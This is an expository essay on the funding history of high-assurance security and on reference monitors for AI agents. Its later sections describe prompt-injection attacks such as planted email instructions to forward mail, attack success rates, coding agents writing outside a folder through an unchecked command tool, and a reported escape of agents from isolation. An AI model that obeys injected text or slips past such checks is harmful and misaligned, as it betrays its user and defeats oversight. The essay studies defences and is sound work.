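| Supporting equipment, such as secure terminals and file encryption | $5.70 million |
| Interim measures for existing systems | $4.9 million |
| Exploratory research | $10.95 million |
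| Total | $29.55 million |

Anderson explained that the research line was so large because there had been "no on-going program of exploratory development in the past". Many of the items should have been finished long before, for much less money, but few people had been interested. The panel budgeted only about $1 million for methods of certifying systems. Nobody had yet proved a program of more than a few hundred lines correct, and Anderson hoped that other agencies would pay for the very large effort needed to make proofs practical.

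There was money for security in 1972. IBM had just announced that it would spend $40 million on it over five years, more than the panel wanted for its whole program. Anderson did not know the details, but IBM seemed to be starting with improvements to one of its existing products.

The Air Force began a programme, which Schell managed for several years. According to Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, the responsible command ordered its staff to stop in August 1976, and they had finished shutting the programme down by September 1977. They had completed $8 million of work. A full prototype, with specifications that the military could use to invite competing bids, would have cost about $10 million more over four years.

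The Air Force had some reason to hesitate. The panel had estimated that the whole prototype would cost $8 million, but by 1976 the programme had spent about that much and needed an even larger sum. The comparison is rough, because Schell's figure covers the whole programme, not just the prototype. But cost cannot have been the only reason, since the Air Force also ended parts of the programme that already had funds.

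The research had not failed either. A kernel of about 1,000 instructions had run on a minicomputer in 1974, and Multics slowed by less than 1 per cent when engineers added the checks a kernel would make. Schell also doubted that stopping the research saved money. When one large system failed to keep classification levels apart as promised, Air Force sites had to obtain security clearances for many more people and spend millions of dollars on extra equipment.

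### The committee of 2005

Nearly thirty years later, the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (PITAC) spent almost a year examining federal research on security. The figures in PITAC's *Cyber Security* (2005) are for fiscal year 2004:

| Agency | Security research | Long-term share |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $40–150 million | Very little, if any |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | $76 million, including $58 million for research projects | Much of it, though drifting towards shorter projects |
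| NSA | About $50 million | About a fifth, with 6 per cent going to universities |
| Department of Homeland Security | $18 million | About $1.5 million |
| ARDA, a research office for the intelligence agencies | $17 million | Not given, though a third went to universities |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | $9.7 million | Mainly short-term |
| National Institute of Justice | $7 million | Not given |

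These sums total $218 million to $328 million, excluding the Department of Energy and the armed services' own laboratories. Security research as a whole was therefore not short of money. But PITAC estimated that only 10 to 25 per cent of the federal money went to fundamental research on civilian systems, including the commercial products that the military used.

DARPA had changed the most. It had once spent a large part of its budget on open research with a horizon beyond five years. By 2004 it was classifying more of its programmes and depending on NSF-funded researchers for new ideas.

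The best evidence of a shortage came from the NSF's Cyber Trust programme, which received 390 proposals in 2004 and funded 32 of them with $31 million. Reviewers thought at least a quarter deserved support, so about 65 good proposals got nothing, and most successful applicants got much less than they had asked for. The reviewers were judging their own field, and the programme's first year may have attracted an unusual number of applicants. Even so, its success rate of 8 per cent was only half that of the NSF's computing directorate as a whole.

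Scarce funding also affects what researchers propose. PITAC quoted William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering, who told Congress in 2001 that researchers become conservative when money is short because bold proposals are unlikely to survive peer review. PITAC added that agencies should not penalise programme managers for some failures, because doing so would limit funding to work with predictable results.

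PITAC asked for another $90 million a year at the NSF, which would have roughly quadrupled the existing programme. It also wanted to double the number of academic security specialists, which it put at fewer than 250. The committee's charter expired that June, and President George W. Bush did not renew it. The NSF's spending grew more slowly than PITAC had wanted. In the mid-2010s the successor to Cyber Trust awarded about $75 million a year, compared with the roughly $120 million that PITAC's increase would have produced, without adjusting for inflation.

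Contributors to The Next Wave, the NSA's research journal, similarly wrote that after decades of investment, most work on system security had produced ad hoc defences and variations on "attack and patch", with little fundamental science. The shortage has been of long-term money in particular.

### Australia drops the seL4 group

In May 2021 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, announced that it would no longer maintain the group that had verified seL4, and it gave different reasons to different people. The group had joined CSIRO in 2015, when the agency absorbed the research institute where it had written the proof.

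According to microkerneldude's *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021), a post on Heiser's blog, managers told staff that the seL4 group did not fit a new strategy built around AI, and told the unions that CSIRO was leaving areas that lacked critical mass, were not at the scientific cutting edge or did "not have sufficient market demand". In iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*, a spokesperson said the technology was mature and "now well supported outside the organisation". Sadler's *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* reports that CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, then told the Australian Senate that seL4 was mature and open source, which made it hard to build an industry on it, and that AI was the priority.

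Heiser founded the group and was angry about the decision, so his account is partisan, but he answered the scientific criticism by pointing out that the group's work on time protection had produced four papers in the previous two years and won three best-paper awards. By then the group had about 14 full-time CSIRO staff and the equivalent of six more at UNSW, and Heiser blamed managers for not replacing people who left.

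Heiser also thought CSIRO contradicted itself by claiming both that demand was too low and that outsiders supported the technology well. But the two claims are compatible, because companies can use free software, and even contribute to it, without paying its inventors enough to support a research group.

Marshall's precedent was an earlier kernel from the same researchers, which had gone into two billion mobile devices for a one-off fee, with no continuing royalties. microkerneldude's *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (2021) corrects him on one point, noting that this kernel was seL4's predecessor, not seL4.

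CSIRO was not cutting its total spending. Less than two weeks earlier it had announced $100 million over four years for five growth areas, including AI, and the government had set aside another $50 million for a national AI centre. The restructuring threatened up to 70 jobs, while CSIRO created about 100 new positions.

iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* reported that UNSW took over the seL4 group with six months of funding. According to Heiser, one industrial partner ended a project worth several million dollars after paying most of the money. The others moved their contracts to UNSW. Trustworthy Systems says an Australian Research Council grant made some of the group's later proofs possible.

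The Air Force in 1976 and CSIRO in 2021 both withdrew as sponsors after the first results had worked, and expected others to continue the work. Schell reported that the Air Force overestimated the chance that industry would solve the problem. CSIRO pointed to outside support, and its expectation was more accurate because the seL4 Foundation, UNSW and Proofcraft kept the work going, though the proof of the new scheduler was not finished until 2026.

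### What Schell blamed

Schell gave his fullest explanation in a 2014 interview, *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*, with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser asked whether anyone had ever begun work on a security problem a decade or two before it became urgent. Schell pointed to the Anderson panel, but said he would not expect to find many more cases, and that even those he knew of had seldom delivered their results when they were needed.

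His first example from industry was Multics, whose makers anticipated cloud computing by decades but earned little from it. Another was Intel, which built protection features inspired by Multics into its processors when transistors were scarce. Schell's own kernel, GEMSOS, was one of the few systems that used them.

Schell's general explanation was that US companies reward executives less the longer an investment takes to pay off. He also thought the government lost its sense of urgency about skilled adversaries when the Cold War ended. That second cause cannot explain why the Air Force closed his programme in 1976, during the Cold War.

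Muehlhauser suggested two further causes, that funders prefer easy projects and that institutions are bad at long efforts. Schell replied that other fields with the same handicap still sustain long-term research. He believed that security also had opponents with an interest in its failure, and he gave several examples:

- The security industry earns billions from flaws in ordinary products. The Black Forest Group, a consortium of very large companies, gave up on a high-assurance system for managing encryption keys because it thought vested interests made the project impractical.
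- Researchers need unsolved problems. Schell had heard that some of them opposed making the Orange Book a standard because it dampened interest in research.
- Intelligence agencies benefit from weaknesses they can exploit, and the NSA both protects systems and breaks into them.
- Governments spent billions on surveillance that looked for attacks on weak systems, and very little on stronger systems.

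Schell also cited Bell's report that Dan Schnackenberg, a Boeing engineer, believed the NSA had put every maker of A1 systems out of business. The NSA had promised secure products of its own, which discouraged customers from buying commercial ones, but never delivered a product with an A1 rating. Schell said he had seen such tactics himself.

Schell heard several of these claims second-hand, and he was not a neutral witness, since he had co-founded a company that sold verifiably secure systems. Conflicts of interest like those he described are plausible, especially at the NSA, but they do little to explain the best-documented episodes. CSIRO had no rival product to protect. Schell's own 1979 list of reasons for ending the Air Force programme contains only bad judgements and mentions no one who wanted the kernel to fail.

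### Explanations from economics

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to show how good products can disappear when buyers cannot tell them from bad ones. Suppose that a secure system costs $130 to make and is worth $150 to its buyer, while an insecure one costs $90 and is worth $100. If half the systems are secure and buyers cannot tell which, they will pay at most $125. The maker of the secure system would lose at least $5 on every sale, so it leaves the market. Buyers will then pay at most $100 for the insecure systems that remain, and nobody has a commercial reason to fund research into secure ones.

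The usual remedy for buyers' ignorance is independent inspection, which the Orange Book provided. It didn't create a market for the highest class, A1, which accounted for only four of the 76 evaluations that Lipner counted. The certificates came late and applied to old versions, which weakened the remedy, but many buyers could see the grades and still chose lower ones. Ignorance does help explain the Air Force's decisions. Schell complained that attention to "gimmicks" such as handprint analysers led people to overlook serious weaknesses. He added that evaluators used friendly users instead of attackers to test programs that labelled output by security level. PITAC found a related problem in the commercial market, where makers added features that customers asked for and the extra complexity often created new security flaws.

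A different problem arises when the people who decide on security do not bear the losses. In 2001 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge (no relation to the panel's author), compared banks in several countries. American banks had to refund customers who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal unless the bank could prove the customer wrong. In Britain the burden of proof fell on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. British banks became careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, despite spending more on security.

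Schell found the same fault inside the Air Force, where staff offices could approve a computer's security controls without being responsible for any breach that followed. He contrasted this with military cryptography, which faced the same enemy and drew on the same defence budget, but where technical experts had to certify each device and were responsible for the result. Allied codebreakers had also shown the danger of weak cryptography by reading German and Japanese messages throughout much of the Second World War. The Air Force wanted examples of enemy agents caught breaking into its computers before it would take that threat seriously, even though competent agents would avoid being caught.

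The long wait for results explains more of the shortage. A company that expects a 15 per cent annual return should pay no more than $25 today for a result worth $100 in ten years, and only $6 if the result will take twenty. Digital began planning its VAX kernel in 1979 and cancelled it eleven years later, before selling any copies. Governments do not need a profit, but their officials may change jobs before the research produces results. The Air Force would have needed to pay for four more years, and the benefits would have come later still, when someone else was in charge.

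The difficulty behind CSIRO's decision was that it could not keep the benefit of seL4 for itself, not that the benefit was slow to arrive. The proof had been finished for almost twelve years, and customers were already using the kernel. But anyone may copy seL4 and its proofs, so a car maker in China gets the same advantage as a firm in Sydney. Economists call such a product a public good and expect private companies to provide too little of it. PITAC used this argument to say that governments should pay for fundamental research. But it applies to governments too, because a national agency sees little reason to fund something that benefits the whole world. Marshall's reply to the Senate followed this reasoning.

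Of the three cases, secrecy matters mainly to the 2005 findings. Most academics have no security clearance, and many universities refuse classified work, so when DARPA classified a programme it excluded the people most likely to work on long-term problems. PITAC noted that open research often helps classified systems, while classified research can rarely help commercial products. By contrast, the Air Force programme published its reports, and seL4 was open source, which CSIRO gave as one reason for dropping it.

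### The case that buyers were right

There are good grounds for thinking that this research was held back by a lack of demand rather than a lack of funding. The government paid for evaluations at the NSA for more than a decade, and vendors got them free. DARPA's HACMS programme funded the work on the autonomous helicopter, and its successor, CASE, tried to extend the same methods to larger systems. If customers had wanted the results, companies would have had a strong reason to finish the work.

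In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson argued that security is expensive to set up and a nuisance to use, so people judge from experience how little of it they can get away with. Because the damage had been small, they decided they did not need much. On this view, a company that spends $1 million to prevent losses of $200,000 has made a mistake, even if the kernel it bought is well designed.

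The argument is sound for losses that victims notice and pay for themselves. A shop can count stolen card numbers and compare what the thefts cost it with the price of better software. But experience is a poor guide to espionage, which leaves the victim's files where they were. Schell compares this to the Enigma machine, whose cipher German commanders trusted throughout the war, reasonably given the evidence they had. Experience is also a poor guide to rare disasters. If many companies have a combined thousand years of operation without an attack that hits all of them on the same day, those years are little evidence about the risk of one.

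Lampson's buyers are also choosing among products already on sale, so their choices do not show how much to spend on inventing better ones. The proof and tools for seL4 took about 20 person-years, but nobody had to repeat that work for the next customer. That effort looks excessive for one buyer but small when spread across every car and aircraft that uses the kernel. The low demand for A1 systems is good evidence against paying to build more of them in the 1980s, but weak evidence against research that might have made them cheaper.

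### The budgets of 2025 and 2026

US computing research has lately depended on an annual budget dispute between the White House and Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the administration requested $3.9 billion for the NSF in fiscal year 2026, 56.9 per cent less than the previous year's $9.1 billion. According to NSF's tables, the request would have cut the computing directorate's budget from $989 million in 2024 to $346 million, while raising AI spending across the agency by 3 per cent to $655 million.

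The tables do not list security's share separately, but they show how little money it could have received. Without AI, the computing directorate's budget would have dropped 90 per cent, from about $647 million to $62 million.

Congress rejected this and gave each of the five main research agencies more than the administration had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. The NSF received about $8.75 billion. In the spring of 2026 the White House asked for almost the same cut again, with $3.96 billion for the NSF in 2027, according to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026). The request would also cut $207 million from the Pentagon's basic research and $1.07 billion from its applied research. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) calculated that the NSF would make 2,100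 research grants under this plan, compared with 5,800 in 2025.

Proposed cuts may do some harm even if Congress rejects them. PITAC had argued that stable funding mattered as well as the amount, because people enter a field only if they expect a future in it. After a change in July 2025, the NSF's main security programme was still open but no longer accepted education proposals.

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts the government-wide request for computing research in 2026 at $7.8 billion. Of this, $2.8 billion is for AI, and cyber security competes with ten other areas for the rest. CSIRO also prioritised AI in 2021.

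DARPA's recent programmes cover both short and long horizons. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, offered $29.5 million in prizes for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. Such systems are useful, but they speed up the patching that Anderson's panel distrusted. DARPA's PROVERS programme pays teams to make formal proofs practical for ordinary engineers, and some of those teams work with seL4. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set up in 2023 to back risky research, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to get AI systems to produce work along with proofs that the work meets a specification.

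Philanthropists have funded the tools. In 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets gave $18 million to projects that combine AI with mathematical proof. Investors have put more money into companies. Harmonic, which trains models to write proofs in Lean, raised $100 million in July 2025. Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library, and Google DeepMind has worked on Signal's. These companies expect results within months, and a firm that verifies code it already runs keeps much of the benefit. Delay and open results, the two obstacles that best explain the earlier shortage of money, are therefore much smaller for them.

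AI has done less to lower the cost of the earlier stages, such as building the logic and the processor model used in the xv6 proof.

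## Can a reference monitor keep an AI agent within its permissions?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, send email and run commands. It usually has all the rights of the person who started it. On the shared computers of the 1970s, Bob had to get Alice to run his Trojan horse before it could steal the payroll file. If Alice has an agent that reads her mail, Bob may only need to send her an email.

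This works because Alice's request, the developer's standing instructions, the emails and the web pages all reach the agent's model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from material to work on. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in that material to steer the model. TechSpot reports that Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term in 2022. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives a typical case, in which someone emails an assistant and tells it to forward all its owner's mail to a third party.

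*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hijacked agent is a confused deputy. Like Tymshare's compiler, it uses one party's authority to serve another. If Alice may read the payroll file and send email, a checker that looks only at her row of the access matrix will let a hijacked agent read the file and email it out. Capabilities would have solved the compiler's problem, but a language model mixes the two parties' instructions, and tracing a value from the model's input to its output is still an open problem.

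### Rules in the prompt

The simplest defence is to add a rule to the standing instructions, such as "never send payroll data outside the company". Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-0 by Default* that such rules meet none of Anderson's three requirements. The rule is not always invoked, because it works only if the model follows it. It is open to tampering, because it reaches the model in the same input as Bob's email, which can contradict it. Nobody can analyse it completely, because its effect depends on a large neural network.

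AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and messaging app. It also has 629 attack cases, in which the agent encounters planted instructions while doing one of these tasks. When Hempel and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with no defence, 47.0% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate was 49.2% when they marked untrusted text as data, and 44.6% when they repeated the user's request after the untrusted text.

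Newer models resist attacks better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues report that none of 949 attacks worked on an undefended GPT-5.5, and 1.5% worked on Claude Fable 5. But these attacks did not adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that large-scale adaptive testing has found successful attacks on every leading model it covered. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an attacker that adapts its injections to the defence and succeeded in 8.2% of cases against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, protected by a filter that had stopped every fixed attack. Anderson's objection to tiger teams applies here too, since a model that resists every attack in a test may fail against the next one.

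### Checks outside the model

The check can instead go in the harness, the ordinary software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. The model's output is then only a request, which the harness grants or refuses by rules that Bob's email cannot change. Such a check can be tamper-proof and always invoked, but many existing checks are neither.

Some checks run in the same process as the agent, with the same rights. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) argues that an agent able to run code can skip or alter these checks, which is the same problem as Bob's program writing to the access matrix. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of today's governance toolkits and proposes a mandatory layer beneath all agents.

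Li and colleagues looked for gaps systematically. They took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-systems textbooks and searched for the counterpart of each in AI agents:

| Verdict | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over intact | 11 | Reading files |
| Degraded: the agent has the function, but the limit on it fails if the model disobeys or takes a route that nobody checks | 26 | Limits on which folders an agent may write to |
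| Changed, so the usual reasoning about it fails | 14 | A log of the agent's actions that the agent itself can rewrite |
| Missing | 65 | A limit on the memory a task may use |

Agents gained the functions of an operating system in about three years, mostly without the protections that engineers had built around those functions over five decades. Only four of the 11 intact mechanisms are protections, and all four sit at the boundary between the agent and the host computer. The host's operating system still keeps Alice's files separate from Bob's, but it treats everything the agent does as Alice's own action, so it cannot tell whether the agent is following her wishes or those in Bob's email.

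Documentation often does not show whether code or only a prompt enforces a limit, so Li and colleagues tested 25 of the mechanisms on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all connected to the same model. In Gemini CLI's most permissive mode, the file tool blocked writes outside its assigned folder, but the general command tool did not. In all five runs with a real model, the model used the command tool to write a file outside the folder, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had blocked the write. The check was not always invoked because it covered only the file tool, when it should have covered the whole process.

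The tests also showed breaches of least privilege and tamper-proofing. In all 45 runs, helper agents had the same file permissions as the agent that started them. All three products reloaded saved sessions without checking whether anyone had altered them.

Li and colleagues reached 84 of the 116 verdicts by reasoning from documentation and design, without a test or a published measurement. The total of 65 also gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing audit log, so it is only a rough measure of exposure. The finding about single tools is firmer because it came from running the products, though it holds only for the versions tested.

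### CaMeL: fix the plan first

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, puts the check outside the model and settles what the agent will do before the agent reads anything untrusted. It builds on Willison's proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection* (2023) to divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans the actions but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools.

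Suppose Alice asks her agent to send the payroll summary to Carol, the company's auditor, whose address is in the latest email from the office. Bob has managed to plant two instructions in that email. One tells the agent to forward all of Alice's mail to him. The other gives an address of his own as Carol's. From Alice's request and the descriptions of the tools, the privileged model writes a short program, here in simplified form:

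```
mail    = get_latest_email(sender="office")
address = quarantined_model("Find Carol's address", mail)
summary = read_file("payroll summary")
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

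1. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as coming from an outside source.
2. The quarantined model reads the email, including Bob's two instructions. It cannot forward Alice's mail, because it has no tools and the program has no line that forwards anything. It can still be fooled about the address and return Bob's. The interpreter gives the address the same untrusted source as the email.
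3. The interpreter reads the summary and labels it as readable only by Alice, Carol and the payroll staff.
4. Before sending, the interpreter runs the policy for `send_email`, a short function that returns "allow" or "deny". The policy here requires every recipient to be on the list of people who may read the message. Bob's address is not on the list, so the interpreter refuses, or asks Alice.

Bob's first instruction fails because the plan was fixed before anyone opened the email, and the second fails because of the labels. The system did not have to recognise an attack in either case. The labels do much the same job as the \*-property, except that they list readers, whereas the Bell–LaPadula model compared levels.

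The policy matters as much as the mechanism. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a stricter rule that never allows a message to go to an address from an untrusted source. That rule would stop Bob too, but it would also refuse Carol's real address, because it arrived in the same email.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's labels do not always record when a secret influences which steps a program takes. This creates a covert channel like those in the military kernels. They designed a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof in Lean that untrusted or secret data cannot influence a result without the label showing it, apart from what an attacker can learn from whether a program finishes. An agent they wrote in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

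### How much usefulness CaMeL gives up

Hempel and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo in October 2026, using GPT-4.1 as the agent each time:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 47.0% |
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | 40.1% | 9.5% |
| Progent, which limits each tool by rules written for the task | 78.2% | 11.5% |
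| CaMeL, with its policies on | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| Kairos | 85.1% | 2.7% |
| Kairos, refusing whatever its policy cannot vouch for | 42.7% | About the same as Kairos |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as without a defence. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a separate run in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and the agent completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Yet *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) said that CaMeL kept "comparable task performance".

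Much of the difference comes from the policies. Garby and colleagues found that switching them on halved the number of banking tasks completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues left them off, and on another set of workplace tasks CaMeL then lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points with the two strongest models. But with the policies off, CaMeL would not have blocked Bob's false address, so those results measure only how well it protects the plan. Hempel and colleagues also ran every test without a human user, and a user such as Alice could have approved some of the refused actions.

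Better models reduce the loss, but part of it comes from the design. The privileged model has to write a program for data it has never seen, so the form of every tool's output has to be known in advance. Hempel and colleagues had to leave CaMeL out of their open-ended tests, in which the right next step depends on what the agent has just found. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a group of researchers who recommend this trade-off, with designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

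Agents that work by looking at a screen are even harder to protect this way. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of CaMeL for such agents used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The strongest extra checks raised this to 6.57 times, and some misleading images still got past them.

### Kairos: decide later

Kairos recovers most of the lost tasks by letting the monitor wait before it decides. The agent runs unmodified inside a small virtual machine, and the monitor checks the file changes and network requests that cross the machine's boundary. It checks them whichever tool or script produced them, so the agent can no longer bypass the check through a route like Gemini CLI's command tool.

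The monitor refuses an action if one of the operator's rules forbids it. It allows an action if the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email, came from a source the operator trusts and the data is permitted to go to its destination. It holds all other actions while the agent continues working with a temporary copy of any changed files.

Hempel and colleagues describe an online guide that tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever a programmer saves a new version of the code. Harmless guides do this too, so refusing the script would break legitimate work, but accepting it might let malicious code run later. Kairos holds the script while the agent keeps working. When the script runs, it tries to send out the programmer's secret key, and the policy denies the request. A separate language model, called the oracle, then reviews the record and discards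 the script. The oracle can decide only cases that the policy left open, and it can never overturn a denial.

Adding the waiting and the oracle raised the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 42.7% to 85.1%, with no measurable loss of security. Attackers who rewrote their injections to beat Kairos succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The attacks that still worked mostly exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's.

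These are the developers' own results, and the tests did not use the real boundary. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so an adapter translated each tool call into a form the monitor could check. The adapter also supplied details, such as which argument was the destination, that a monitor watching files and network traffic would not have. The monitor traces values by matching text, so an agent could defeat the labels by disguising a value.

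Hempel and colleagues leave the oracle out of the trusted computing base because the monitor checks every action whatever the oracle decides. This reasoning holds for the rule that nothing leaves the virtual machine unchecked. But a mistaken oracle can break the rule that payroll data may go only to approved readers. For that rule, the oracle belongs in the trusted computing base, and nobody can analyse it the way Anderson required.

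Even the guarantee that nothing leaves the virtual machine unchecked holds only if the machine has no way out that avoids the check. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The agents were supposed to be isolated during a security evaluation.

### Counting the ways out

Few developers publish a count of the paths by which an agent can reach the rest of the system. Son published one for Governed MCP, which checks tool calls inside the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The first version of the paper claimed that the check covered all 123 paths. Son withdrew that claim in July 2026, after a rebuilt test listed 59 paths, 43 of which went through the check.

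Ten of the other 16 paths need no check, because they only return descriptions or don't access anything protected. The remaining six can store data, fetch it or pass messages without a check, and Son has put off closing them until a later version. The check covers 43 of the 49 paths that need it, or 88%. This is not complete mediation, because an attacker could use any of the six to bypass the check.

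Even this count assumes that the kernel has no exploitable bugs. Anima OS's kernel has about 194,000 lines of code and is probably larger than GCOS III, which Anderson judged far too big to analyse.

Agents that are each secure can also be insecure when combined. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied teams in which one agent gives work to another and CaMeL protects every agent. The receiving agent treats the message as a request from its own user, so untrusted text that the sender copied into the message becomes a trusted instruction. Every successful attack on these teams used this flaw. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, that any such team with an untrusted data source has the flaw. Their version of the protocol sends untrusted values separately, with the labels attached. This reduced successful attacks from 0.2% to zero but lowered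 the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points.

### Who writes the rules

Even a monitor without gaps needs a policy, and the people who know what the agent should do rarely write it in a form a machine can check. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives the example of a firm that sends an agent to look for weaknesses in a client's websites. The client's letter permits tests on all its subdomains, using only two kinds of request and no more than 10,000 requests. A person would find this clear enough, but a monitor's policy must also specify whether a subdomain counts if another company hosts it, whether the agent may follow a redirect to a different domain, and how to count requests sent in a batch.

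Users also leave decisions to the agent on purpose. If Alice says "pay the bill in this file", the file's contents determine who receives the money. *AutoDojo* measured how leaving decisions open affects attacks on banking tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence. Attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left the most open, and in 13.9% when the request specified everything.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes stating what must remain true instead of listing the permitted actions. A contract for booking a trip might say that spending stays within €2,000 and that the traveller's passport goes only to the consulate. With every tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the call respects the contract, and a small program checks the proof before the call runs. If instructions injected through an email tell the agent to send the passport to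 anyone else, no valid proof exists and the call does not run. As with xv6, nobody has to trust the author of the proof. Ciliberto and colleagues concede that writing a contract that captures what people intend is a substantial task. The parties must also trust the contract's description of what each tool does.

### Harm from permitted steps

Most of these policies check one action at a time, so they can miss harm that is visible only across the whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that must close every incident report, or pass it to a specialist, before it finishes. If the agent stops early, it breaks the rule without making a forbidden call. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL to check the complete plan before any tool runs. It builds a model of the plan's possible steps and tests the rule on every path. Because it simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a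 safe plan. It also needs a plan in advance, which open-ended tasks do not have.

Other actions are harmful only because of where they happen. Governed MCP allowed a command that renamed the files in a folder. This would usually be harmless, but the folder held a website, and the command hid every page. Son's system asks a language model to judge what each call means. On a test set, it caught 30 of 37 dangerous calls and wrongly refused 9 of 64 harmless ones. With only the fixed rules, it caught 10 of the dangerous calls. The model can sometimes take account of meaning, which fixed rules do not, but people cannot analyse it as they can a fixed rule, so it cannot meet Anderson's third requirement.

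### Asking the user

Designers often leave the doubtful cases to the user. Ciliberto and colleagues object that approving every action defeats much of the purpose of having an agent, but asking only about doubtful cases helps less than it seems to. In Kairos's ordinary runs, the policy allowed 83% of the actions by itself. The oracle approved all but one of the rest, and that refusal was a mistake, so a person in its place should have answered yes every time. At that rate, a user would face about 34 questions in a task with 200 actions. Someone who always answers yes is likely to stop reading the questions, and this approval fatigue would let a malicious request through.

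Approvals can also become outdated. Li and colleagues note that a permission granted once keeps applying to later actions, including ones the user never considered. According to Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, an action may also change between approval and execution. They propose tying each approval to the exact final action and allowing it only one use. This closes that gap, but the system must ask the user again whenever the action changes.

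## Can an AI model itself be held to these standards?

CaMeL and Kairos protect an agent's owner by checking the actions its language model attempts. They give no assurance about the model itself, so a hospital that uses a model to advise patients cannot rely on them to establish whether the advice is sound. The hospital would need the kind of evidence that engineers once had to produce for an A1 kernel: a precise policy, a structure that people can analyse, a system small enough to examine in full, and a controlled origin.

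A language model is a neural network that uses a long calculation to guess what comes next in a text. The calculation multiplies by numbers called parameters, which nobody chooses. A training program starts with random values and adjusts them many times until the network predicts its training text well. Further training then rewards the answers that people or other models prefer.

Developers publish policies of a sort, in long documents about how their models should behave. But the documents are in English and depend on words such as "harmful", which nobody has defined precisely enough for a proof checker. Bell and LaPadula could state a kernel's policy in three conditions because a kernel only has to decide whether a subject may use an object.

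A well-designed kernel also has parts with separate jobs, which reviewers can examine one at a time. A neural network has layers, but they all do similar arithmetic, and no single layer holds what the model has learned about medicine. Researchers have traced some behaviours to particular groups of parameters, but they cannot yet list everything a large model might do, so they cannot show that their analysis is complete, as Anderson required.

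Size makes this worse. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Reading one every second would take more than 31,000 years. The program that does the arithmetic is far smaller, and engineers could verify it, but their proof would show only that the arithmetic was done correctly.

Developers can partly meet the demand for a controlled origin. A digital signature lets a customer confirm that a model's file is the one the developer released. Cryptographers can also prove that a particular answer came from a particular model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which produces such a proof for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. But zkGPT does not yet handle long answers or training, during which someone could plant hidden behaviour.

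### What researchers have proved about neural networks

Researchers have proved useful facts about much smaller networks, and since 2020 they have held an annual competition for programs that do this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs and a statement about the outputs. The program must prove the statement for every input in the range or find an input for which it is false.

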